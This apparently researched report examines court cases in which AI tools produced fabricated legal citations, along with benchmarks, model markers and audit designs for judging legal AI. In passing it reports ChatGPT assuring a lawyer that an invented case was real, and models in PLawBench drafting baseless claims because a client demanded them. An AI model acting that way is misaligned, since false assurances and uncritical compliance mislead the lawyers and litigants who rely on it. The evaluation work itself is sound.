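Until early 2026, all the evidence pointed to rapid growth in cases involving fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues at Princeton found a steady rise in the earlier data, and in February Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Fortune (2026) reported that such cases appeared two or three times a month before Charlotin started the database, and about five times a day by May 2026. Some of that growth must come from Charlotin and others looking harder.

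The latest figures, which Robert reports, suggest the opposite. The daily rates are calculated on the assumption that the last count runs to 23 November, when her article appeared.

| 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second quarter | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third quarter | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth quarter so far | 117 | 2.2 |

The fall of 27 cases from the first quarter to the second is small enough to be chance. If cases arrive independently, the difference between two such counts will typically vary by about √(462 + 435), or 30. The fall of 86 from the first quarter to the third is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance.

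Reporting delay is a more serious problem. Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and he added 879 over the next six months. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as they seem to, only about 700 of the cases now in the database were decided after 17 May: 376 in the third quarter, 117 in the fourth, and about 210 in the rest of the second, assuming that quarter's decisions were spread evenly. The other 175 or so additions must be older decisions that he had not found by 17 May.

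A similar backlog now could account for much of the apparent fall. About 205 decisions would have to be missing for the third and fourth quarters to match the second quarter's daily rate. A backlog of 175 would cover most of that number if nearly all the missing decisions were recent. Some of those missing in May were probably much older, so delay is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it makes the fourth-quarter figure almost useless for now.

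Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Better tools seem the more likely cause. In the Princeton tests, newer models did not always invent fewer citations, but looking up sources does help, and many chatbots can now search the web. A decision also comes months after the filing, nearly four in *Mata* and about five in *Fletcher*, so models released in autumn 2026 can have had little effect on decisions from the summer.

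The errors may also have become harder to notice. The errors the judges listed in *Fletcher* and *Farris* all involved real authorities or the facts of the case. The Ninth Circuit shared the Stanford researchers' concern that inaccurate accounts of real cases "may prove more dangerous" than invented ones. Charlotin counts false quotations and misrepresented cases, but only after a court has recognised them. If AI tools now produce fewer fake cases and more bad summaries of real ones, his count could fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

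Judges may also be writing less about the problem as it becomes familiar. A judge who would have written ten pages about a fake case in 2023 might now strike out the brief in a line or two, or ignore the citation. The English judges wrote only a few sentences on *R v J*. This is a guess, since no source measures how often it happens.

Changes by legal publishers can also disrupt the searches. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw changed the wording of the warning it attaches to decisions that discuss hallucinated cases. The author found out only because an alert tracking these decisions had stopped working. There is no sign that this affected Charlotin's searches, but fewer search results do not necessarily mean fewer cases.

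British figures do not show the same decline. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 76 cases in early September. By early November his list had 101, according to Bot Mutiny. Lee includes suspected and disputed errors, and some of the additions may be old cases that he had only just found. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. That search also covered other AI problems, including a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement.

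The number of American decisions has probably stopped growing and may have fallen somewhat since the first quarter. Charlotin should have found most of the missing decisions by next spring, which will make the third-quarter figure much easier to interpret.

### The missing denominator

Even an accurate count of decisions would not give the error rate of AI-assisted legal work. The number of cases in the database is roughly

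A × f × d × w × c

where A is the number of AI-assisted filings, f is the share that contain false material, d is the share of those that someone notices, w is the share of those that a judge writes about, and c is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. Nobody knows any of the five.

The fall from 462 cases to 376 could mean that people filed 25% more AI-assisted papers and the share with errors fell by 35%. The count would fall by about as much if the only change were that judges and opponents noticed 41% of the papers with errors instead of 50%. The number of AI-assisted papers filed matters just as much. If people filed 100,000 in the first quarter, 462 cases would be about one in 216. If they filed ten million, it would be about one in 21,600.

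*Lnu* shows how easily false citations can go unnoticed. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in Sethi's opening brief. The judges checked his other briefs only because they already had doubts about him, and they found five more invented citations in two other cases. One was "*Eduardo v. Garland*" again, so either the AI tool had invented the same case twice or someone had copied it from one brief to another. Lee thinks the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower court decisions never appear in print. Many lawsuits also settle before a judge has any reason to read the briefs closely.

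Charlotin thinks the problem attracts too much attention. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He is surely right that 2,334 decisions in more than three years is tiny compared with the number of filings courts receive. But most of those filings were written without AI, especially in the early years, and the count excludes errors that nobody caught. Even Charlotin, who knows the decisions better than anyone, has no special way to estimate the rate.

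Charlotin also has a product in this area, an automated citation checker called PelAIkan, which he developed using the database and offers to demonstrate. His view that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue" fits with offering a technical fix, but playing down the number of cases is not a good way to sell one.

### Failures of lawyers or of products

Judges overwhelmingly treat these cases as failures by the lawyers. The lawyers in all four American decisions could have avoided trouble by reading the cases they cited, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look them up. Some lawyers keep citing fake cases even after a warning. Scientific American describes one in Alabama who promised a court he would not do it again, then cited more of them "at the end of the very next sentence". Better marketing or product design would not have made that lawyer careful, although a more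 accurate tool might have saved him from the consequences.

The argument against the products is that they encourage this kind of trust. Schwartz got confirmation from ChatGPT that an invented case was real. CoCounsel, which produced the false quotations in *Farris*, comes from the company that owns Westlaw, which American lawyers use to check quotations. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. She holds them responsible for their filings, but argues that vendors should not let "their marketing outgun their disclaimers". The Sixth Circuit had already answered this kind of argument when it said that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even if it comes from a trusted provider.

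The decisions cannot show how much the products are to blame. A court can sanction those who appear before it, and the software's maker is almost never among them. Judges would therefore write much the same decisions whether the tools were excellent or terrible. They rarely need to find out which tool the lawyer used, what its maker had promised, or how often it makes the same mistake.

The duty to read what they cite seems a good enough answer for lawyers, who have the training and charge for the work, but it is much less convincing for self-represented litigants. These litigants are also responsible for their filings, but many use a free chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they may not be able to tell whether a real case supports their argument. Pfefferkorn points out that professional training and ethics guidance for lawyers will not help them.

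## Tests built from real legal work

Court decisions reveal AI mistakes after people have filed documents containing them. A law firm choosing an AI tool needs to learn about its mistakes sooner, and several companies and research groups now publish work-sample tests that could help. These tests require a model to do a lawyer's work, such as writing a memo or reviewing contracts, instead of choosing one of four answers.

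### From a client's problem to a score

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has released 500 legal tasks with rubrics for marking them. Lawyers based the tasks on questions they get from clients or put to chatbots themselves, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). For each task, the lawyer wrote 10 to 30 criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of an answer. The lawyer rated each criterion from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" and gave it a weight between −10 and +10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. Other experts later checked the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

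One task concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and the man is charged with felony wiretapping because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best defence strategy before trial. The table shows eight of the 23 criteria and how a hypothetical answer might score on them. The two negative weights are illustrative values from the ranges for their ratings, "detrimental" and "critically detrimental".

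| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the leading federal appeals decision for the region | +10 | Yes |
| States that people may record police officers on duty in public | +10 | Yes |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment does not allege a knowing mental state | +9 | No |
| Recognises what *State v. Mueller* held about intent | +8 | No |
| States that the search may have been illegal | +6 | Yes |
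| Suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor first | +3 | Yes |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −5 | Yes |
| Mentions other pretrial motions or defences, such as suppressing evidence | −9 | No |

The score is the total weight of the criteria that are true of the answer, divided by the total of the positive weights:

(10 + 10 + 6 + 3 − 5) / (10 + 10 + 9 + 8 + 6 + 3) = 24/46 = 52%

One extra sentence about suppressing evidence would cut this to 33%. That penalty reflects the rubric author's view of the case, and it seems harsh for an idea that many defence lawyers would at least consider after a search without a warrant. The full rubric also has four criteria about whether the officer could expect privacy, although Scale AI told authors not to repeat themselves. An answer that misses this one point therefore loses marks four times, for a total of about a fifth of the positive marks.

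### The main tests compared

Harvey, which makes the legal assistant of the same name, created BigLaw Bench. Former lawyers at large firms wrote its 100 tasks, and its rubrics deduct marks for hallucinations and irrelevant material (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *JudgmentBench*, 2026). Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores rose from about 60% with GPT-4o and its rivals to 90% with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The test is not much help in choosing between leading models that all score about 90%, and Harvey is adding legal research and other countries' law to it.

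APEX, made by Mercor, covers law, medicine, consulting and investment banking, with tasks that experts write from their daily work. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 100 hidden tasks per profession, with eight attempts per task. Law was the easiest of the four. The best model, GPT-5, met 77.9% of the criteria in law, while the best score in investment banking was 63.0%. A model's scores on the same task had a standard deviation of about nine points across the eight attempts, so a single attempt is an unreliable measure of how well a model does that task.

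OpenAI's GDPval includes tasks from 44 occupations, including legal work. Graders compare two pieces of work instead of using a rubric. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version and uses blind comparisons to give each model a single chess-style rating, according to its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. That rating combines results from all the occupations, so a high one is only weak evidence of skill at legal work.

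The Chinese test *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions adapted from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. Of these, 750 are case analyses. In another 60, a client tells a muddled story and leaves out facts that decide the case, and the model earns marks by asking about them. In the remaining 40, the model must draft a court document for a client who makes unreasonable demands and misuses legal terms. Models often drafted whatever the client asked for, even a claim by someone with no right to sue. They also cited repealed statutes.

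GPT-5.2 came first on PLawBench with 69.7%, but its lead may come from an arithmetic error. The paper lists its average for drafting documents as 68.6%, but the two scores behind that figure, 58.3% and 63.4%, average 60.8%. With the lower average, its total would be 67.4%, and the older GPT-5 would lead with 67.8%.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Legal tasks | Marking | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
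| PRBench | Lawyers' and clients' questions | 500 | Weighted rubric, model marker | 50% (November 2025) |
| APEX | Work of large-firm associates | 100 hidden, 25 public | Pass/fail criteria, model marker | 77.9% (November 2025) |
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | Part of a wider set | Blind comparison of two answers | A rating across all occupations |
| BigLaw Bench | Former large-firm lawyers | 100 | Rubric with deductions | About 90% (February 2026) |
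| PLawBench | Chinese judgments, consultations and cases | 850 | Weighted rubric, model marker | 69.7% (January 2026) |

Developers have since replaced all the models behind these percentages, so the scores show what models could do about a year ago. Readers also can't use this table to rank the tests by difficulty, because their rubrics differ so much. The best score on the harder half of PRBench's legal tasks was only 37%.

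### Agents with a whole case file

The most recent scores come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives an agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, much as a partner would brief a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks from 24 practice areas. The typical task has seven source documents and 57 criteria, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026).

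In one task, a fictional software company is being sold for $458 million. Some of its contracts let the other party withdraw or renegotiate if the company changes hands. The agent must find those clauses among eight important contracts and many papers that are less relevant, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents. The criteria range from simple facts, such as an exclusive licence that stops being exclusive after a sale, to the total financial exposure across all the contracts.

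A task passes only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Most supervisors would judge a first draft less strictly, but the standard is reasonable for work that nobody will check again.

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI have tested recent models on Harvey's 120 private tasks. The Artificial Analysis results below are from early December 2026, and those from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) are from 19 November.

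| | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Astra for Law 6.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Tasks passed by the best model | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| Criteria met by the best model | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Tasks passed by GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% (second) | 16.3% (twelfth) |
| Markers | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Separate check for hallucinations | Yes | No |

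The pass rate for tasks is lower than the rate for criteria mostly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a model had a 94.4% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently, it would pass only 3.7% of tasks (0.944⁵⁷). Astra for Law 6.2 passes many more than that because its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Without such clustering, a model would have to meet 98.8% of the criteria to pass half the tasks.

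The hallucination check probably explains much of the disagreement over rankings. Artificial Analysis compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives the whole task zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had 0.06 material hallucinations per task, scored about the same in both rankings. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 0.62 per task and scored 23.3% with Vals AI but 13.1% with Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, because it had 0.75 per task yet scored slightly higher with Artificial Analysis (7.2%) than with Vals AI (5.0%). The markers and software must therefore matter too. With only 120 tasks, a score of 20.8% also has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

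Strict marking also makes mistakes in the rubric more serious. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. One such criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass, so as many as 14% of the 120 tasks may have been impossible in the earlier version. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported results from that version in July, when Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. The two organisations' new scores are not comparable with their old ones, so the rise since July does not measure progress.

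These tasks come with the documents, and Vals AI switches off internet access. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the law themselves. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and every link led to the right authority.

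The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85.4% with partial credit. Without search tools, it scored only 8.7%. In another 4.3% of runs across all models, the answer met every criterion but failed because of a bad link. The models averaged 44% in health law and 15% in family law, so a firm's results could depend heavily on the areas of law it practices. The models date from February to June 2026, and current ones may well do better.

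### When a model marks the answers

Most of these tests use models to mark answers, because lawyers are expensive and the rubrics contain thousands of criteria. The Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* shows how inaccurate this marking can be. It tested three models on the 2025 exam for the National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a set of facts. The official examiners marked the models' papers out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same papers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

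| Candidate | Total from examiners | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, from examiners | Legal provisions, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 out of 30 | 28 out of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 out of 30 | 28 out of 30 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 out of 30 | 28 out of 30 |

GPT-4o gave comfortable passing marks to three papers that had clearly failed. Its marks were 63 points too high on average, but subtracting 63 from each would not correct them, because GPT-4o also misjudged the differences between papers. The examiners' marks spanned 29 points from best to worst, while GPT-4o's spanned five and reversed the order of the top two. Its marks were close to the examiners' only for language, which was the papers' strength. The examiners also found the papers convincing at first, but then noticed errors such as a reference to a nonexistent article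 of the procurement law.

The study covers only three papers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. GPT-4o also had to award up to 30 marks for a category as broad as "legal provisions". It is much easier to check whether an answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, which may be why newer tests report better agreement. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of 341 criteria, while any two of the lawyers agreed on 83.4%. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5.4, since agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person.

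What the remaining disagreement does to a score depends on how the test adds up the marks. The lawyers passed 67.7% of the criteria. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, so its average was

67.7 + 5.6 − 7.0 = 66.3%

The errors nearly cancelled out, but they don't under all-or-nothing marking, where one wrongly failed criterion fails a perfect answer. GPT-5.4 failed about one in ten of the criteria that the lawyers had passed (7.0/67.7). If these errors were random, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass only 37% of the time. But Drozdov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed with the lawyers' verdict on 86.7% of whole answers, so its errors must be concentrated in a few doubtful answers.

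An AI model that marks one kind of task much as human experts do may not do so on another. Shi and colleagues compared three models' marks with those of human experts. GPT-5.1's marks had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' on case analysis but only 0.47 on client consultations. They chose Gemini 3 Pro as the marker, whose correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out generous marking, because a model that gave every answer 20 points more than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation with them.

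Human markers also struggle with rubrics. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 BigLaw Bench tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some answers against Harvey's rubrics and compared others in pairs, choosing the better one. The rubric rankings had an average correlation of 0.15 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.91 for the pairwise rankings. The pairwise comparisons also took less than half as long.

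That result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. Taken one at a time, comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%, so much of the advantage came from combining many comparisons. The researchers also set the intended order themselves. If a weaker prompt produced a clumsier memo with the same legal content, a rubric about content would be right to give it the same score. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose between two products because their rubric scores differ by a couple of points.

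### Rare errors and missing facts

These tests use longer documents and messier problems than the bar exam, and some penalise bad advice instead of merely withholding marks. But, as with the Vals report on legal research, work with a serious error can still score highly. Suppose a memo on the wiretapping case satisfies every positive criterion, avoids the two negative ones and cites one invented decision. None of the 23 criteria covers invented decisions, so the memo scores 100%. Adding a criterion for them with the maximum penalty of −10 would only lower the score to about 94%, because the positive weights total around 155.

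Among the 15 leading entries in Artificial Analysis's tests, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria, 96.0%, but also had the most material hallucinations. It averaged 1.68 per task, roughly fifty times as many as Astra for Law 6.2. A buyer who looked only at the share of criteria met would have picked the model that hallucinated most. It is better to count material hallucinations separately and give zero to any task that contains one. However, checking work against the supplied documents may not expose a false account of a case that is not among them.

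Most of the tests also supply the facts in advance. Harvey's folders do this in the same way as the File in the bar exam's drafting tasks, but are much larger. *Recursa* (2026) describes a newer part of Harvey's benchmark, in which an imaginary law firm has 266 client matters and 9,288 files, and the agent has to work out which ones bear on each of 250 tasks. In one of Thomson Reuters' own tests (2026), the agent gets only an antitrust complaint against a client and must research the law on each claim and possible defence before writing a memo. Neither agent can phone the client to ask what happened. Of all these tests, PLawBench's 60 consultations come closest to that part of the job.

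### Whether anyone has checked the scores against practice

PRBench, APEX, PLawBench, Legal Research Bench and Harvey's agent benchmark report no comparison between a model's score and the quality of work that lawyers later filed or sent to clients. They mostly check whether experts accept the criteria and whether the markers agree with lawyers. Both checks are useful, but it is still unknown how well these scores predict the quality of legal work in practice, and the same is true of GPT-4's bar exam score.

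Looking at which side won wouldn't help much either. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. The nearest thing to outside evidence is Harvey's research on which outputs legal professionals prefer. According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey found that hallucinations were one of the main factors in those preferences, and this finding led to the new hallucination check.

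## Designing an evaluation that predicts fitness for practice

Few AI tests come with evidence that their scores predict anything outside the test. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model tests from leading research conferences. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The Oxford-led review stops in 2024 and leaves out tests published by companies, so it misses many legal AI tests.

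About 38% of the tests drew on human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing such material with a maths contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score won't predict how well it calculates with awkward ones. The bar exam's drafting tasks are similarly flawed as a predictor of legal research ability, because the Library always contains the law the candidate needs.

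A test that is meant to predict fitness for legal work could follow four steps:

1. Name the job and the person who will use the tool to do it.
2. Choose the outcome that the test should forecast.
3. Test the tool together with its user.
4. Check whether the scores forecast audited results in practice.

### The job, the user and the outcome

"Legal work" is too broad to test. Bean and colleagues recommend defining precisely what a test covers and what it leaves out. A law firm might write: "Second-year associates use the tool to draft replies to motions to dismiss in federal employment cases, with two days for each." This specifies the courts, the type of document, the deadline and the reviewer's experience. The field of law matters too. Drozdov and colleagues found that models did about three times as well in health law as in family law. The firm's results would be of little use in judging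 how safely a tenant with no lawyer could use the same tool, since most tenants, unlike associates, can't judge whether a case supports an argument.

An evaluation would do better to forecast the share of filed briefs in which an independent auditor finds at least one serious error in the cited authorities than to forecast sanctions, which are rare and depend on someone noticing the error. An auditor can measure this share within weeks of filing, whatever the judge or the opponent does.

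Checking a brief's cases against court records still misses some bad work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes recent research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Every case in such a brief may be real and correctly described. Auditors could identify missing arguments by comparing the brief with earlier filings, but only a lawyer who knows the client can judge whether dropping an argument was a mistake.

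### What to count

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authorities | Decisions or statutes that do not exist | All citations, and all documents |
| Misrepresented authorities | Real ones that the document misquotes or that do not support the point | All citations, and all documents |
| Severity | Errors at each level of a fixed scale | All documents |
| Willingness to report finding nothing | Answers of "no authority found" | Questions with no authority, and separately questions with one |
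| Consistency | Tasks with no serious error on any run | All tasks |
| Errors left after review | Errors in the version the lawyer would file | All citations, and all documents |

The first two measures need both the number of false citations and the number of briefs that contain them, because false citations tend to cluster. A firm would much rather find 20 false citations in two briefs than the same 20 spread across 20 briefs.

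Software can do most of the checking for fabricated citations. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a tool that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. A person then has to look up only the flagged ones. As Hicks points out, finding misrepresented authorities still requires reading each case carefully, so counting them takes far more work.

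The evaluation should grade errors by severity. Regulators in Utah already do something similar with an AI system that renews prescriptions. When the system and a physician disagree, reviewers grade the risk with an established academic scoring method (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). A legal scale might run from a wrong page number, to a real case that gives only weak support, to an invented or overruled case on a point that decides the motion. The results should show the number of errors at each level, because an average could make a brief with twenty wrong page numbers look worse than one with an invented case.

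To test whether a tool reports that it found nothing, an evaluation needs some questions with no supporting authority. It also needs ordinary questions, because a tool that always replied "no authority found" would get a perfect score on the first kind. Demir's test mixed the two kinds.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Most tests report how often a model is right on one attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured how consistently models are right. They gave 18 models 544 problems that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried each problem six times.

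The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On the strictest measure, a model had to succeed on four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 in a row, and the same five averaged only 86%. If a model gets c of n tries right, the chance that k tries drawn from them are all right is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model solves three variants every time and the fourth on five of its six tries. It has succeeded on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%. But for the fourth variant the formula gives 5/15, so the whole family scores only 33%.

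These figures don't transfer to legal work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. On the text-only problems, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. The method can be adapted more easily. A legal version could put each research question in four forms, with different names and wording, and change the state or a key fact in one of them so that the answer changes too. In 8% of the wrong answers in the original study, models had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. A legal research tool makes much the same mistake when it gives the usual rule to a client who falls under an exception.

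Repeated runs also show whether asking a question twice is a useful check. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so it made nearly all of its mistakes every time. A lawyer who reran such a question would usually get the same wrong answer and might feel reassured. Other models' mistakes varied more between runs, so a second run would have exposed more of them.

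### Testing the tool with its user

The third step uses closed cases so no client is put at risk. Each associate writes some briefs with the tool and some without, in random order and under the usual deadline. The researchers keep both the tool's draft and the version the associate would sign. Auditors then check the cited authorities without knowing who or what supplied them.

The tool that writes the best drafts may not produce the best filings after associates review them. Suppose tool A fabricates 1% of its citations and associates miss one in ten of those, so 0.1% of the citations they file are false. Tool B fabricates 0.4%, but its confident style and neat links lead associates to miss four in ten, so 0.16% of the citations they file are false. A test of the drafts alone would favour tool B. Comparing the filings with briefs written without AI shows whether either tool makes the firm's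 work worse.

The fewer citations a tool invents, the harder it is to measure how many of them associates catch. If a tool invents one citation in 1,000, then 3,000 citations will contain about three invented ones, too few to estimate the catch rate. Researchers can plant false citations in some of the drafts to get a larger sample, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. People who know they are in a study also probably check more carefully than they would in ordinary work, so the trial will tend to overstate how many false citations they catch in practice.

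### How many citations to check

By the rule of three, a vendor that wants to claim with 95% confidence that its tool fabricates fewer than one citation in 1,000 would need about 3,000 independently checked citations with no fabrications. If the checkers find any, the vendor needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Fabrications found | Citations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
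| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good tool can easily fail the smallest version of this test. A tool that fabricates one citation in every 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a fabrication. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the vendor would have to check about 19,500 citations and allow up to 12 fabrications. The vendor should set both numbers before testing begins, because checking until the result looks good makes it more likely that a tool exceeding the permitted rate will pass.

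The 3,000 checks must also be independent, but citations in the same brief are not. With 20 citations per brief and the same modest clustering as in the Butler Snow example (a ρ of 0.1), the vendor would need about 8,700 citations from 435 briefs. It could instead check one random citation from each of 3,000 briefs, which avoids the clustering but requires many more briefs. Kelly and colleagues had the same difficulty with families of similar problems, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single problems. Researchers who find errors in legal work could resample whole briefs in the same way.

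Even a proven rate of 0.1% leaves a 2% chance that a draft with 20 citations contains an invented one (1 − 0.999²⁰).

### Comparing test scores with audited filings

No court or firm has to wait for a perfect test before checking whether an existing one works. A validation study could take six tools, rank them by their scores on hidden tasks and publish the ranking. Over the next year, auditors would draw random briefs that lawyers had filed with each tool's help and check them without knowing which tool was involved. The results might look like this:

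| Tool | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Filed briefs with a serious error | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Rank in the audit | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a tool's two ranks and n is the number of tools. Here every d is 1, so the result is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. A random ranking would agree with the audit at least this well about 3% of the time, which is decent evidence that the test predicts something.

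The hard part is collecting enough briefs. Auditors would need about 370 briefs per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool that makes serious errors in 2% of briefs and one that makes them in 6%. They would need about 3,800 per tool to distinguish 2% from 3%. A realistic study could therefore separate good tools from bad ones but could not rank tools with similar error rates.

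The lawyers could also distort the comparison. If careful firms buy the expensive tool, its briefs will contain fewer errors even if the tool is no better. The study should therefore run inside firms that have at least two of the tools and assign the tools to cases at random. Range restriction, which lowered the correlations in studies of the bar exam, would also affect this study. Researchers can test a weak tool on a mock brief, but no sensible firm would use it for a real one, so the filings would come only from the better tools.

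Even without the vendors' help, courts and academics could estimate how often federal briefs cite invented cases. The federal courts keep their filings in one online system, PACER, and the Free Law Project has a free archive of many of them. Anyone could draw 1,000 briefs at random and check every citation. If ten contained an invented case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Counts of court decisions can't provide this rate because they leave out the total number of briefs. A matching sample from before ChatGPT would show how many bad citations lawyers produced without it.

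A random audit of this kind cannot separate AI-assisted briefs from the rest unless lawyers declare what they used, and those with something to hide may not. It would also miss most litigation because, as Hicks notes, the vast majority of cases are in state courts, whose records are much harder to collect.

### Release in stages

A firm or regulator can allow a tool under supervision instead of banning it or trusting it fully. In autumn 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, with less supervision as it treats more patients. The state had already agreed to a similar arrangement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medication. The details below come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

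| | Nolla Health | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards | 500 patients, daily | Next 1,000 requests |
| A physician reviews a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets stricter rules for pilots like Nolla's than the table does. It requires two physicians to approve each early prescription, at least 95% agreement, and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require the system to hand the patient to a person. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, and a severe failure returns it to full review.

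These stages can expose a bad system quickly, but they can't establish that serious errors are very rare. If none occur in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Hard stops are even more difficult to test. If 5% of patients should trigger one, 300 cases include only 15 that should, and a system that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%. Agreement rates may also be too high if physicians see the system's choice before making their own.

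Doctors and consumer advocates have objected to these pilots. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending an earlier pilot run by Doctronic, saying that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Public Citizen (2026) worried that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That concern is reasonable for rare errors. If three prescriptions in 1,000 are dangerous and a physician reviews a random 100 of the 1,000, the sample has a 73% chance of including none of the dangerous ones.

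About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reports mostly shows that the first stage was working.

### What a legal version would need

A lawyer's own check cannot loosen in the same way. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry from whoever signs the paper, however well the tool has done so far. A firm could relax only the extra checks it adds on top, for example like this:

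1. Associates use the tool on closed cases, and nothing goes to court.
2. For the first 150 live briefs, a second lawyer reads every cited authority before filing, without seeing the signer's notes.
3. After that, the second lawyer does the same for a random tenth of briefs.
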